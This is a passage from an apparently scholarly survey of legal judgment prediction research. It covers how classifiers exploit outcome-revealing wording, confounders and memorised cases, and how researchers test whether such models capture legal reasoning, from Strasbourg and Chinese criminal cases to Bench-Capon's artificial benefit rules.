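It is hard to measure how much of a score comes from the wording. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt. The study used 13,253 judgments of the UK Employment Tribunal, which decides disputes between workers and employers. One judgment often decides several claims, such as unfair dismissal and unpaid wages, so the researchers predicted the result of each of the 33,158 claims separately, as a win, a loss or "other" (for example, an order to submit more evidence). The input was a few words naming the claim and a summary of the facts, about 80 tokens long. A language model wrote the summaries from the judgments, under instructions designed to keep the outcome out.

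The language model DeepSeek v3.1 extracted the results of the 32,030 training claims. For the 1,128 test claims, an expert read the full judgments and labelled the results by hand. Two law PhD students who specialise in employment law then predicted each test result from the same short inputs as the models, and marked every claim whose input revealed it. Of the 1,128 claims, 289 (25.6%) were marked by at least one student, so the instructions had not kept the outcome out of every input.

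The best model, a linear classifier much like the one Aletras and colleagues used, reached a macro-F1 of about 0.62, compared with about 0.51 for the students. It used the 5,000 most frequent three-word phrases. DeepSeek reached 0.47 when prompted without examples and 0.54 with five. The classifier could learn from 32,030 results how often each kind of claim succeeds, while the students had to estimate this, so its higher score does not mean that it is better at employment law.

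All the standard classifiers except one that counted single words did better on the claims that the students had marked as leaky. Watson and colleagues suggest that phrases revealing the outcome usually contain several words, as in "was unfairly dismissed", so a classifier that counts single words cannot detect them.

They then had DeepSeek sort the 5,000 phrases by whether each one plausibly disclosed the result. It flagged 200, or 4%, including "respondents failed to" and "sought to amend". Three experiments used this list:

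| Experiment | Macro-F1 (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Original classifier, all phrases | 62.3 |
| Classifier trained on the 200 flagged phrases alone | 56.1 |
| Original classifier, flagged phrases hidden at test time | 60.9 |
| Classifier retrained without the flagged phrases | 61.6 |

With 4% of the phrases, a classifier gets within about six points of the full score and beats the law students by about five. A classifier that never sees the flagged phrases loses less than one point. Watson and colleagues conclude that models use giveaways when they can, but that real signal remains without them. Both can be true because the phrases are redundant. A summary that contains "claimant failed to" probably contains other signs that the claim lost, so a classifier deprived of one sign can use the others.

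Whether those other signs are legal facts or more leakage depends on the quality of the list, which doesn't look very reliable. A law professor and a PhD candidate each judged the same sample of 30 phrases without seeing DeepSeek's answers, and they agreed with each other on 73%. DeepSeek's answers matched the PhD candidate's on 67% and the professor's on 53% (16 of 30), which is close to chance for a yes-or-no question.

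The sample also contained only ten of the roughly 4,800 phrases that DeepSeek had labelled harmless. If one in twenty of the 4,800 did reveal the result, the masking would have missed 240 such phrases, more than the list removed. A list of phrases also cannot capture a judge's choice of which facts to include, such as mentioning the green paint and leaving out the note.

The list probably also includes phrases that could have been written before the outcome was known. A claimant may ask to amend a claim well before the tribunal decides it, so "sought to amend" could appear in a document from before the judgment. Another flagged phrase, "unauthorised deduction from", was one of the strongest signs of a win, but it seems to come from the name of a common type of claim, unauthorised deduction from wages. A classifier that gives it a high weight may simply have learned that such claims often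 succeed. Some of the 56.1 therefore probably comes from information that a lawyer would have had before the judgment.

Watson and colleagues reply that their experiments need broad coverage of strong cues, not a perfect list. This is reasonable for the experiment with the 200 phrases alone, which shows that a small set of mostly outcome-related phrases can predict outcomes fairly well. It is less convincing for the retrained classifier, which can still learn from any phrase the list missed. The drop of 1.4 points at test time is also small. If it were a drop in accuracy, it would amount to about 16 of the 1,128 claims. The experiments do not show how much of the 61.6 is leakage that the list missed, or how much of the rest has anything to do with law, given that some outcome classifiers rely on punctuation and function words.

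### Documents written before the decision

Texts written before the decision cannot leak it, so they would give better evidence of real signal. The European Court of Human Rights publishes some. For roughly 15% to 20% of applications, it sends the government a summary of the facts as the applicant describes them, with questions to answer, often years before it gives judgment. Medvedeva and colleagues matched these summaries to the later judgments, trained the same kinds of classifier on each type of text, and tested them on decisions from a later year.

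| Year of decision | Linear classifier, judgment facts | Linear classifier, pending application | HIER-BERT, judgment facts | HIER-BERT, pending application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| 2017 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| 2018 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 2019 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| 2020 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

The scores are macro-F1. The fall from 0.92 to 0.64 that Medvedeva and McBride cite comes from the year with the widest gap. In the three years before, HIER-BERT lost 0.16 to 0.18. In 2020 the advantage of the judgment facts disappeared. The researchers compared the length, vocabulary and mix of countries with those of earlier years but could not explain why.

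From 2016 to 2019, HIER-BERT beat the linear classifier by 0.05 to 0.13 on judgment facts, but by at most 0.02 on pending applications. So HIER-BERT's advantage came mostly from using something that only the judgments contained. This may have been longer phrases, since the linear classifier's 100 most important phrases averaged about 2.5 words on judgments and 1.4 on applications. That fits the tribunal study, where only the classifier limited to single words gained nothing from leakage.

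The difference between the scores on judgment facts and on pending applications reflects more than leakage, because an application also contains less information. It gives only the applicant's side, whereas the Court hears the government before writing its own account. A good lawyer would also forecast less well from the application than from the Court's findings. The 2019 results seem to reflect this one-sidedness. With applications as input, the linear classifier's F1 was 0.73 for violations and 0.57 for the other cases, whereas with judgment facts the two were nearly equal.

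Medvedeva and colleagues ruled out length as the explanation. Judgment facts are slightly longer, so they cut text from the middle until the lengths matched, and the linear classifier's scores stayed about the same. They conclude that the final ruling affects how the Court formulates the facts. That is probably true, but even a shortened judgment includes the government's side. Separating the effect of the ruling from the effect of this added content would require something like a neutral summary of both parties' submissions, written by someone who did not know the result.

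An American experiment suggests how much the information given to a model can matter. Karl Branting and co-authors tried to predict whether a complaint about a lawyer's misconduct would lead to an investigation. Using the complainants' own words, their best model had a weighted F1 (an average in which common outcomes count for more) of 0.52. Adding the codes that intake staff had assigned to the allegations raised it to 0.70. If the staff assigned the codes before anyone decided whether to investigate, the gain came from trained readers turning laymen's stories into legal categories that were easier to predict from, and not from leakage.

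Ordinary lawsuits are also hard to forecast because most never reach a ruling on the merits. Semo and colleagues collected about 10,800 complaints that opened American class actions, in which one person sues on behalf of many. Their models were 63% to 67% accurate at predicting whether the claimants would win, depending on the model and the part of the complaint it read. Legal experts who tried a sample got 53%, while always answering "lose" would be right for 51% of the whole collection. But 49% of the cases had settled, which counted as a win, and 42% ended in a dismissal that nobody contested, which counted as a loss. Even an expert in the law can't tell from that knowledge alone whether a company will prefer to pay, so the low scores are poor evidence about the legal ability of the experts or the models.

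Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, treat settlement as a separate outcome. Using 102,721 American civil cases, they forecast a win for the plaintiff, a loss or a settlement. They made a forecast at each new filing, using only what was on the record by then, and tested on cases that began later than the ones they trained on. The forecasts were right 61% of the time, against 45% for always predicting settlement. A simpler version using basic data such as the area of law, the court and the type of party was right 58% of the time. Adding the text of the filings, the results of similar earlier cases and the records of judges and law firms improved accuracy by only three percentage points.

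A small group of cases was easier to predict than the average. When the model gave a win or a loss a probability above 90%, it was right 95% to 97% of the time, but it was that confident for only about one document in twenty. Among cases of similar length, forecasts did not improve as the file grew, though one would expect them to. Some of what decides a hard case may never enter the public file, or the law may leave the answer open. Lera and colleagues say their data cannot separate these explanations. A judge's description of the facts removes much of both uncertainties because she writes it after weighing the evidence and settling the legal question.

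Lawyers' briefs are also available before the ruling, and contain more law than complaints do. Tippett and colleagues analysed the briefs in 444 federal employment cases in which a party asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. Citations to precedent predicted the result best, and the most successful model grouped briefs by the cases they cited in common. Medvedeva and McBride report that this model had a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.48, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Tippett and colleagues infer that good lawyering may come down to good legal research. The model can't show this by itself, because a lawyer with a strong case can cite the standard precedents because they fit, and a wealthy client can pay for a longer search. In either case the citations would predict the result even if the model ignored what the precedents decided.

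Forecasts based on documents written before the outcome can be more than 70% accurate. In *The Predictable Court*, Stiglitz (2026) trained a transformer on fifteen years of US Supreme Court decisions, filings and oral arguments, and tested it on the term that began in October 2024. It predicted 82% of the cases and 74% of the individual votes correctly, while the leading crowd of human forecasters got 76% of the cases and 80% of the votes right. One term contains few cases, so the model's lead on cases is uncertain. According to Stiglitz, the model learns the justices' preferences, such as one justice's possible sympathy for criminal defendants. So, like the model of Katz and colleagues, it may forecast well without applying any law.

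### Judgments the model has already read

A language model can also repeat an outcome from memory, without finding it in the input, because judgments are public and the test case may have been in its training data. This is contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, which is also a concern for a well-known test of tax law. Watson and colleagues point out that the training data may also include later judgments and commentary about a case, so the model may have learned the result even if it was never trained on the judgment itself.

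Masking phrases does not stop a model from remembering cases from its training data, but testing it on cases later than that data helps. Raina and colleagues chose a small set of recent Strasbourg cases for this reason, but GPT-5.4's knowledge extends to the end of August 2025, past the date of some of them. They discuss contamination as a remaining risk. Memory can't have helped much in their study, though, because the model barely beat always answering "violation".

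To look for memorisation more systematically, Ovcharov compared 4,908 decisions from before 2024 with 1,099 from 2025 onwards. All nine models were slightly less accurate on the recent ones, by 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points. If memory explained the drop, it should be largest for the models that could not have seen any of the 2025 decisions. Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick certainly could not have seen them, but they lost 2.4 and 2.1 points, about as much as the others. This is some evidence against memorisation, but most of the tasks asked for details such as the type of court or the form of the document, which a model can usually work out from the text. Memory would matter more for outcomes, which the test included only for French cases.

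*Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs* (2025) tested for memorisation by using GPT-4o-mini to replace the case names and citations in extracts from American judgments with invented ones, leaving the facts and legal discussion unchanged. A model that had only memorised which name goes with which rule should then do worse. This test is weaker at detecting memorised outcomes, because a model might recognise a well-known case from its facts.

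The Chinese competition described earlier avoided the problem of memory by testing on new judgments, but the fact descriptions came from those judgments, so their wording could still reveal the outcome. Medvedeva and McBride recommend avoiding both problems by collecting documents from pending cases and waiting for the court to decide. Medvedeva and co-workers have built an online system, JURI, that forecasts Strasbourg decisions this way with around 70% accuracy. The drawback is the delay, which can be several years at Strasbourg.

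## What outcome classifiers rely on in the text

Even a fact description that the verdict has not influenced contains details that are not legal reasons. An account of Harker's case would mention that he returned the bicycle, but it would also include his job and the date. A classifier could use his job, the date or even the commas in the text as a shortcut, just as it can use phrases that reveal the outcome. Since 2022, several groups have tried to find out which parts of the text drive the predictions, mostly for BERT-type classifiers of Strasbourg or Chinese cases, and some have tried to fix the faults they found.

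### How to trace a prediction to the text

The simplest method blanks out one word at a time. If $o_y(D)$ is the classifier's score for outcome $y$ on text $D$, and $D_i$ is the same text with word $i$ blanked out, the attribution score of that word is

$F_y(i) = o_y(D) - o_y(D_i)$

Suppose a classifier gives "guilty" a score of 0.80 for Harker, and 0.55 without the word "green". The attribution score of "green" is then 0.25, so the prediction for this text depends on the word, but the score does not show why. Fresh paint suggests that Harker treated the bicycle as his own, but the word may also just happen to be common in convictions. A score of zero does not even show that a word is irrelevant to the prediction. If "sprayed" and "green" are each enough for the classifier, blanking out only one changes nothing, so both get zero even though the prediction depends on at least one of them being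 there.

Integrated gradients, a more elaborate method, partly avoids this problem. It starts from an empty text $x'$, moves in small steps to the real text $x$, and adds up how strongly the output $f$ responds to each input along the way:

$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i)\displaystyle\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$

The scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the real text and its output for the empty one, so interchangeable words tend to share the credit. A list of scored words doesn't show how the model combined them. For example, "beaten" can score highly whether or not the model has represented who beat whom.

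Small edits, as in the irrelevant-detail test, are easier to interpret. If deleting a comma changes the predicted verdict, the model has changed its answer for a bad reason. One such case proves that this can happen, but we need the rate over many cases to know whether it matters.

Other methods examine the list of numbers a transformer uses to represent a case. A probe is a simple classifier that tries to predict a legal concept, such as dishonesty, from those numbers. If it succeeds, the numbers contain information about the concept, but the model may not use it. Researchers using concept erasure change the numbers so that a linear classifier can no longer predict the concept from them, and then check whether the outcome predictions get worse. If they do, the model was using the concept or something closely tied to it. Otherwise, the model may ignore the concept, may never have represented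 it, or may represent it in a form that a linear method can't find.

### A bracket and one word in twenty

In *Rethinking the Development of Large Language Models from the Causal Perspective* (2024), Chen, Zhang and colleagues give a striking example of a prediction made for a bad reason. They trained Legal-BERT to predict which articles of the European Convention the Court had found violated. For one case, it predicted no violation. When they blanked out a single square bracket in the phrase "[the first applicant]", it predicted violations of at least five articles.

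Chen and colleagues also scored every word by blanking it out and kept the top 5% of the words in each document. Given only these, Legal-BERT reached an F1 of 0.667, which is 92.13% of the 0.724 it reached on the full texts. The most common of the selected words were "the", "of", the full stop and the comma. They conclude that the model predicts judgments from words with hardly any meaning.

*Knowledge is Power* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) is an earlier version of the same study, with one more author and a second repair method, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence. It says that irrelevant changes altered at least 14.4% of Legal-BERT's judgments, but the highest rate in its results is about 11%. That rate comes from sorting contract clauses by topic, where blanking out a word like "vegetables" can remove the only clue. Across eight kinds of edit, such as blanking out a function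 word or removing a paragraph number, at most 0.5% of the Strasbourg predictions changed. The bracket example shows a real but rare failure of Legal-BERT.

The 92.13% also does not show that the model normally ignores the other 95% of the text. As the formula is written, a word's score measures its effect on the score of the *correct* outcome, so the selection uses the answer. A text made up only of words that push the model towards the right label will produce that label fairly often.

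The list of common words also proves little, since "the" and the full stop would top a count of almost any English text. Chen and colleagues observe that the selected words have roughly the same frequency distribution as the training data, and infer that the model learned the imbalance. But a random 5% of the words would have that distribution too. To show a preference for function words, we would have to compare how often the method selects "the" with how often "the" occurs.

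Their repair changes the way the transformer mixes information between words. Normally it computes a score for each pair of words, and these scores, collected in a matrix $S$, determine how much each word's representation draws on the others. Chen and colleagues ran a program that extracts simple statements from the text, such as "the first applicant had received a supplement", and built a matrix $A$ with a 1 for pairs of words that this analysis connects and a 0 for the rest. The new scores are

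$S' = \alpha S + (1 - \alpha)\, S \odot A$

where $\odot$ multiplies the matrices entry by entry and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. Connected pairs keep their score, while the scores of other pairs shrink to a fraction $\alpha$ of what they were. The macro-F1 for violated articles rose from 0.660 to 0.685. The share of predictions that changed when a function word disappeared fell from 0.22% to 0.11%.

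That is a modest gain, and calling it causal seems generous, because the program finds grammatical statements but has no information about which ones matter in law. The content words in Chen and colleagues' comparison of the two models include "detention" and "search", but also "Ankara" and "Vilnius", which mainly indicate which state the applicant is suing.

### Confounders in the Strasbourg cases

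In *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022) set out to remove misleading signals, including the identity of that state. They call these signals confounders, using the word loosely to mean much the same as shortcuts. They worked with the collection on which HIER-BERT had reached a macro-F1 of 0.82.

The "no violation" class in that collection mixes complaints that the Court examined and rejected with cases that it declared inadmissible, for example because the applicant had missed a deadline. An inadmissibility decision normally opens its facts section with a formula giving the applicant's name, nationality and lawyer. A full judgment puts this information in a separate procedure section, which the dataset leaves out. Because that section comes first, the paragraph numbers in the facts section of a judgment are also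 higher.

| Training cases | Violation | No violation |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 3,551 | 3,549 |
| Inadmissible cases | 0 | 2,608 |
| Cases containing the word "represented" | 17% | 68% |
| Average first paragraph number | 6.1 | 1.8 |
| Average number of sentences | 55 | 35 |

A program that answered "no violation" whenever it found the word "represented" would be right in about 75% of these cases. The neural networks had learned a similar rule, since inserting the word into the facts of a violation case flipped their prediction. When Santosh and colleagues removed the paragraph numbers from the test texts, their baseline's macro-F1 dropped by nearly 30 points to 0.51, not far above the 0.40 for always answering "violation".

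To find more such signals, they trained very small decision trees on single words, removed the words the trees had used, and trained again, repeating this several times. A lawyer who specialises in the Court then sorted the collected words into relevant and irrelevant ones. The words she marked irrelevant to whether there was any violation, such as "represented", "national", "mr" and "lawyer", are hard to dispute. Her choices for the finer tasks are more debatable. She rejected "religious", for instance, because she considered "freedom" the legally relevant word in "religious freedom".

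The repair is adversarial training. Alongside the outcome classifier, a set of extra networks tries to work out from the classifier's internal summary of the case which state is being sued, how long the text is, and which of the irrelevant words it contains. The training adjusts the summary to minimise

$L_{\text{outcome}} - \displaystyle\sum_k \lambda_k L_k$

where $L_{\text{outcome}}$ is the penalty for wrong outcomes, $L_k$ is the penalty that the $k$-th extra network incurs, and $\lambda_k$ sets how much it counts. The summary therefore improves when it helps to predict the outcome and when the extra networks fail.

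Santosh and colleagues then checked whether the repaired model relied on the paragraphs a legal expert had marked as relevant. If she had marked five paragraphs of a case, they took the five with the highest integrated-gradients scores and counted how many she had also marked.

| Task | Agreement, random paragraphs | Agreement, original model | Agreement, repaired model | Macro-F1, original and repaired |
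|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any violation | 28.2% | 29.7% | 34.5% | 0.812, 0.815 |
| Articles alleged | 36.7% | 39.1% | 44.8% | 0.684, 0.668 |
| Articles violated | 36.7% | 40.1% | 46.0% | 0.588, 0.581 |
| Articles violated, given those alleged | 36.7% | 41.4% | 44.9% | 0.682, 0.693 |

The original model's agreement with the expert was barely above chance, and the repaired model's was 6 to 9 points above chance. With at most 50 cases per task, each figure has a standard error of about 3 points. The prediction scores barely changed, so nobody could have detected the problem or the improvement from them. As with the tribunal phrases, a network that loses one signal can apparently rely on another, and Santosh and colleagues suspect theirs shifted to signals they had not identified.

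Agreement with one expert is also an uncertain standard, because she already knew many of the decisions. *Comparative Study of Explainability Methods for Legal Outcome Prediction* (Staliūnaitė, Valvoda and Satoh, 2024) reports that a later study found that experts also agree little with one another about which passages explain an outcome.

Models that predict Swiss judgments can also rely on legally irrelevant text. For *Towards Explainability and Fairness in Swiss Judgement Prediction* (Santosh, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2024), legal experts marked the passages that supported or opposed the judgment in 108 cases of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. The researchers deleted up to four marked sentences at a time and measured how the models' confidence changed. Techniques that had improved prediction did not reliably bring the models closer to the experts' assessments. Replacing the name of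 the lower court, about seven words in a text of 350, flipped some predictions, although that name is not a reason to allow an appeal.

### Elements, weapons and innocent defendants

Comparing highlighted passages requires an expert's opinion about each case, whereas criminal law offers a firmer standard because it specifies the conditions for each offence. An, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Do Charge Prediction Models Learn Legal Theory?*, based three tests on the theory that nearly all Chinese criminal judges use. The theory sorts the elements of every crime into four groups: the person who commits it, the interest it harms, the conduct and the mental state. For theft, these are a person aged at least 16, public or private property, stealing a large amount or stealing repeatedly, and intent to take possession unlawfully. If any of the four is missing, there is no crime.

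Five classifiers were trained on Chinese criminal cases, plus 462 cases of people whom prosecutors had declined to charge because they were innocent. The classifiers picked the right charge 82% to 91% of the time.

The first test checked whether the five classifiers could tell which sentences concern which group of elements. Law students labelled the sentences of 685 cases, and a probe predicted the labels from each classifier's internal numbers. The probe did far better than chance on all five, but it did about as well on a BERT that had never been trained on charges, and better for some offences. For misappropriation of funds, the F1 was 0.746 without that training and 0.700 with it. Ordinary knowledge of language is apparently enough to recognise, for example, that a car hitting something is conduct.

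An and colleagues attribute the decline to shortcuts learned in training. One model treated "did not pay back the money" as part of the offence even when the defendant had failed to repay only after the investigation began, when the crime was already complete.

The second test used 200 cases for each of three pairs of similar charges, with a phrase added to each case that should change the charge. Under Chinese law, for example, snatching property becomes robbery if the offender carries a weapon. The table gives the share of cases in which the model kept the old charge, so lower is better. Lawformer is a transformer pre-trained on Chinese legal cases.

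| Added fact | Correct new charge | BERT | Lawformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The snatcher carried a knife | Robbery | 14.5% | 48.0% |
| The snatcher carried a baton | Robbery | 88.0% | 84.0% |
| The thief hurt his pursuers with a switchblade | Robbery | 26.0% | 33.5% |
| The thief sprayed the guards with pepper | Robbery | 88.0% | 59.5% |
| The accident was on a road closed for construction | Negligent homicide | 79.5% | 97.5% |
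| The accident was on a road with a sewer under repair | Negligent homicide | 96.0% | 98.0% |

BERT had learned to associate robbery with knives but not with weapons in general. The gap of more than 70 points is too large to be explained by a baton being arguably less clearly a weapon than a knife. For the road accidents, neither model had learned much even about the more common wording.

In the third test, An and colleagues deleted every sentence about one of the four groups and checked whether the model still predicted the charge. Lawformer still predicted it in 92% of cases after the sentences about the person were deleted, 88% for the mental state, 84% for the harmed interest and 71% for the conduct. An and colleagues conclude that the models violate the presumption of innocence.

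Deleting the defendant's intention from a text is a much weaker test than deleting the conduct. A text that omits the intention does not deny it, and most people who read that Harker sprayed a colleague's bicycle green would infer something about what he intended. But a charge has no basis if the text does not describe what the defendant did. Even so, the models had little opportunity to learn to predict innocence, because only about half of the 462 innocent cases were in the training data.

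An and colleagues recommend adding innocent cases and designing models that check all the elements before predicting a conviction, but they did not build a model with these changes. Newer language models also have this fault. In the 2026 experiment with matched Chinese cases, they still classified charges as established on a bare accusation.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024) present a broader set of tests in *LJPCHECK*. They borrowed functional testing from software engineering, where testers separately check each thing a program should do. They derived 23 functions to test from the research literature and from interviews with lawyers, a judge and others. They then wrote or adapted 10,800 test cases and ran five leading models for Chinese cases on them.

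| Function | What the model should do | Failure rate, five models |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant details (name, gender, ethnicity, education, time, place) | Keep the charge | 1.5% to 16.7% |
| Same details | Keep the prison term | 2.2% to 30.2% |
| Short invented descriptions of six common offences | Name the charge | 12.4% to 43.5% |
| Several offences in one case | Name all the charges | 33.0% to 66.7% |
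| Surrender, attempt, forgiveness, mental illness, reoffending | Move the prison term the right way | 34.8% to 80.7% |
| Conviction without punishment | Predict no penalty | 78.3% to 98.7% |

Two lawyers who checked the generated cases accepted about 90% of them, so failure rates of a few per cent may partly reflect bad tests. Bad tests can't explain the higher rates. Rformer, the most accurate of the five models, predicted the right charge in 87% of cases on the usual benchmark, but it got 12% to 39% of the short generated descriptions wrong, depending on the offence.

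Of the models compared, NeurJudge responded best to details such as surrender and forgiveness, but its predicted prison terms also changed most often after irrelevant edits. Zhang and colleagues infer that it had learned to react to fine details of every kind without distinguishing the relevant ones.

Training Rformer on nearly eight times as much data cut its failure rate from 23.0% to 8.7% on theft and from 60.8% to 47.0% on cases with several charges, but the rate on mental illness stayed at about 81%. Switching to a larger version of BERT reduced failures on three of the five sentencing factors, by at most 6.5 points, and slightly increased them on the other two. More data therefore helped the model recognise typical cases, but neither change made it reliably predict shorter sentences for defendants who confessed or were mentally ill.

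### Claims that the court rejected

Strasbourg classifiers have a related problem. Their usual label is 1 if the Court found a violation of an article and 0 otherwise, so a 0 can mean either that nobody invoked the article or that the Court considered the claim and rejected it. Valvoda, Cotterell and Teufel (2022), in *On the Role of Negative Precedent in Legal Outcome Prediction*, point out that lawyers learn as much about the law from a rejection as from a violation, since a rejection shows where a right ends.

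A model can do well on the usual labels by recognising what a case is about. In one widely used set of Strasbourg training cases, the Court found a violation in 85% of cases where the applicant alleged a breach of Article 6, the right to a fair trial. A program that recognised every Article 6 complaint and always predicted a violation would have an F1 of about 0.92 on that article without any assessment of whether the trial was fair.

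Valvoda and colleagues therefore trained ordinary classifiers to find rejected claims too. The best F1 was 0.751 for violations but only 0.101 for rejected claims, below the 0.111 of random guessing. A shortage of examples doesn't seem to explain the low score. The training data for Article 13, the right to an effective remedy, contain more rejections (1,197) than violations (1,031), yet the ordinary classifiers identified no rejections correctly.

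They built two alternatives. The joint model chooses between three labels for each article: violated, rejected and not claimed. The claim-outcome model follows the order of the legal process. It first estimates the probability that the applicant claims a breach of the article, then the probability that the claim succeeds:

$P(\text{violated}) = P(\text{claimed}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{claimed})$

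$P(\text{rejected}) = P(\text{claimed}) \times (1 - P(\text{success} \mid \text{claimed}))$

If the applicant has a 0.9 probability of claiming a breach and such a claim has a 0.4 probability of succeeding, the model assigns probabilities of 0.36 to a violation, 0.54 to a rejection and 0.10 to no claim, so it predicts a rejection.

| Model | F1, violations | F1, rejected claims |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | not given | 0.111 |
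| Ordinary classifiers, best score in each column | 0.751 | 0.101 |
| Joint model, best version for violations | 0.772 | 0.162 |
| Joint model using Legal-BERT | 0.770 | 0.219 |
| Claim-outcome model, best version for rejections | 0.748 | 0.240 |

Different models achieved the two best scores, 0.772 and 0.240, although the joint model using Legal-BERT came close to both. The claim-outcome model seems more dependable than the joint model. On a second version of the data, which records only the main claims, its best F1 for rejections was 0.148, while the joint model scored below 0.02.

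Valvoda and colleagues suspect that rejections are hard to predict because the Court usually reaches them by distinguishing the case from earlier ones, so rejected claims have little in common. Their example is a German case in which religious parents caned their children and the state placed the children in foster care. The Court found no violation of the right to family life. On the surface, the case resembles an earlier one in which a child's father had joined an ultra-orthodox religious movement and faced allegations of domestic violence, but there the Court did find a violation. A lawyer would see a closer parallel in a case where the state had kept a divorced father from his daughter because the parents quarrelled during his visits. There too the state had acted to protect a child, and the Court found no violation.

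Unlike the best ordinary classifiers, the best claim-outcome model got the caning case right. But Valvoda and colleagues say that their model learned nothing about the law itself. Claims and violations are both fairly easy to predict, and the model finds the rejected claims by subtracting the violations from the claims.

The errors of a later classifier suggest another explanation. Staliūnaitė and colleagues trained Legal-BERT on the same three labels. Of 842 rejected claims in the test set, it labelled 580 as never claimed, 175 as violations and 87 correctly. It labelled 258 of the 1,355 successful claims as never claimed. Its main fault was therefore failing to detect that the applicant had made the claim, a step that comes before any comparison with earlier cases. The Court may say less about the facts behind a complaint that it is going to dismiss. If so, some of the difficulty comes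 from how judges write the facts, and little of it comes from the law.

### Precedents and legal concepts inside the model

A judge who distinguishes earlier cases cites them, which makes it possible to compare the cases a judge relied on with the ones that shaped a classifier's prediction. Valvoda and Cotterell (2024), in *Towards Explainability in Legal Outcome Prediction Models*, treat the training cases as the classifier's precedents. The direct way to measure the effect of one training case would be to leave it out, train again and see how the prediction changes, but with about 8,000 cases this would take 8,000 rounds of training. They estimated the effect with influence functions instead:

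$\iota(z, z') = -\nabla \ell_{z'}(\theta^\star)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_{z}(\theta^\star)$

Here $z$ is a training case, $z'$ a new case, $\ell$ the model's error on a case and $\theta^\star$ the trained parameters. The last factor measures how the error on $z$ changes with the parameters. $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the training objective, converts this into the shift in the parameters that $z$ causes, and the first factor gives the effect of that shift on the error for $z'$.

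The influence scores correlated weakly at best with the judges' citations. The highest rank correlation was 0.18, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For most kinds of precedent it was negligible or negative, and models with a higher F1 did not match the judges better. Only precedents with the same outcome as the new case showed a clear positive correlation. A model would probably show this correlation without reasoning from precedent, since training on a text labelled "violated" generally pushes its predictions for similar texts towards the same label. Valvoda and Cotterell note that a judge cites only some of the relevant cases, so even a model that used precedent properly would not match the citations exactly.

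Staliūnaitė and colleagues made a similar comparison with paragraphs, using 2,770 cases for which they knew which paragraphs of the facts the Court had referred to in its ruling. They scored every paragraph with integrated gradients and with contrastive explanations, which are meant to show why the classifier predicted one outcome rather than another, such as a rejection rather than a violation. The correlations between these scores and the Court's references were all below 0.1.

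A child custody case illustrates the problem. The classifier correctly predicted that the Court would reject the fair-trial complaint. The paragraph with the highest contrastive score reported that the applicant had failed to submit the required documents, which supports the rejection. The paragraph with the next-highest score reported that somebody else had refused to cooperate with supervised meetings, which Staliūnaitė and colleagues read as support for the complaint. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the classifier weighed the facts oddly or the method described the classifier badly.

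In their last experiment, Staliūnaitė and colleagues used concept erasure on seven types of legal argument and 20 concepts that matter under Article 6, all of which experts had marked in earlier studies. They erased each one from Legal-BERT's representation and predicted the outcomes again. F1 fell by at most 0.26, and no change was statistically significant. They conclude that outcome classifiers are not reliably grounded in legal reasoning.

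Erasing a type of argument seems to have changed almost nothing, despite the fall of 0.26 in F1 for rejected claims. That fall appears to be the difference between 0.39 with nothing erased and 0.13 after erasure. But the score is exactly 0.13 for five of the seven argument types, which suggests that the 0.39 comes from a different set of cases. The test sets also seem tiny, perhaps 22 and 32 cases judging by the steps in which the accuracies move, so even a real effect might not have reached significance.

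The more important limit is that the probe could not detect many of the concepts even before the researchers removed anything. Its F1 on the test cases was zero for 11 of the 20 Article 6 concepts, so erasing those could not have hurt the predictions, whether or not the classifier used the others. The result still counts against the idea that the classifier reasons with these concepts, since a model can't apply a concept it doesn't represent. But the classifier may represent them in a form the probe missed, or use other legal distinctions that nobody had labelled. No one has a complete list of the distinctions in real judgments, which is one reason some researchers train networks on artificial cases with a known rule.

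## Learning how legal conditions combine

In an artificial case, the researcher knows which distinctions matter because she writes the rule first. She then generates cases at random, labels each one by applying the rule, and trains a network on some of them. She tests each condition separately on cases that meet all the others, so only that condition decides the outcome. A network that ignores the condition will get many of these cases wrong, even if it does well on ordinary ones. Because the cases are lists of numbers and yes/no answers, the network can't infer the result from a judge's wording. For the same reason, the cases can show whether a network can work out from outcomes how the conditions of a rule fit together, but not whether it understands a judgment.

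### A benefit for hospital visits

Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, invented a benefit that pays pensioners' expenses for visiting a husband or wife in hospital. A claimant must meet six conditions:

1. be of pensionable age (60 for a woman, 65 for a man);
2. have paid contributions in at least four of the last five relevant years;
3. be the patient's spouse;
4. not be absent from the UK;
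5. have no more than £3,000 in capital;
6. live within a certain distance of the hospital if the patient is staying there, or beyond that distance if the patient is an out-patient.

In conditions 1 and 6, the effect of one fact depends on another. Under condition 1, sex matters only between the ages of 60 and 65. Under condition 6, distance counts for or against the claim depending on the kind of patient, so a linear classifier, which has one weight per input, could not represent that condition.

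Half of the 2,400 training claims met every condition. Bench-Capon built the other 1,200 so that 200 failed each condition, and filled in their remaining facts at random. Every claim also contained 52 irrelevant numbers. He trained three neural networks, with one, two and three hidden layers (groups of units between input and output that combine the facts). On 2,000 new claims they were right 99.25%, 98.90% and 98.75% of the time.

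He then took claims that met every condition except possibly the one about age, and varied the age from 0 to 100. The networks with one and two hidden layers awarded the benefit at almost any age, even to small children. The three-layer network took some account of age and sex, but it accepted people who were far too young and set the age thresholds for men and women 15 years apart instead of five. All three networks treated the distance condition as always satisfied.

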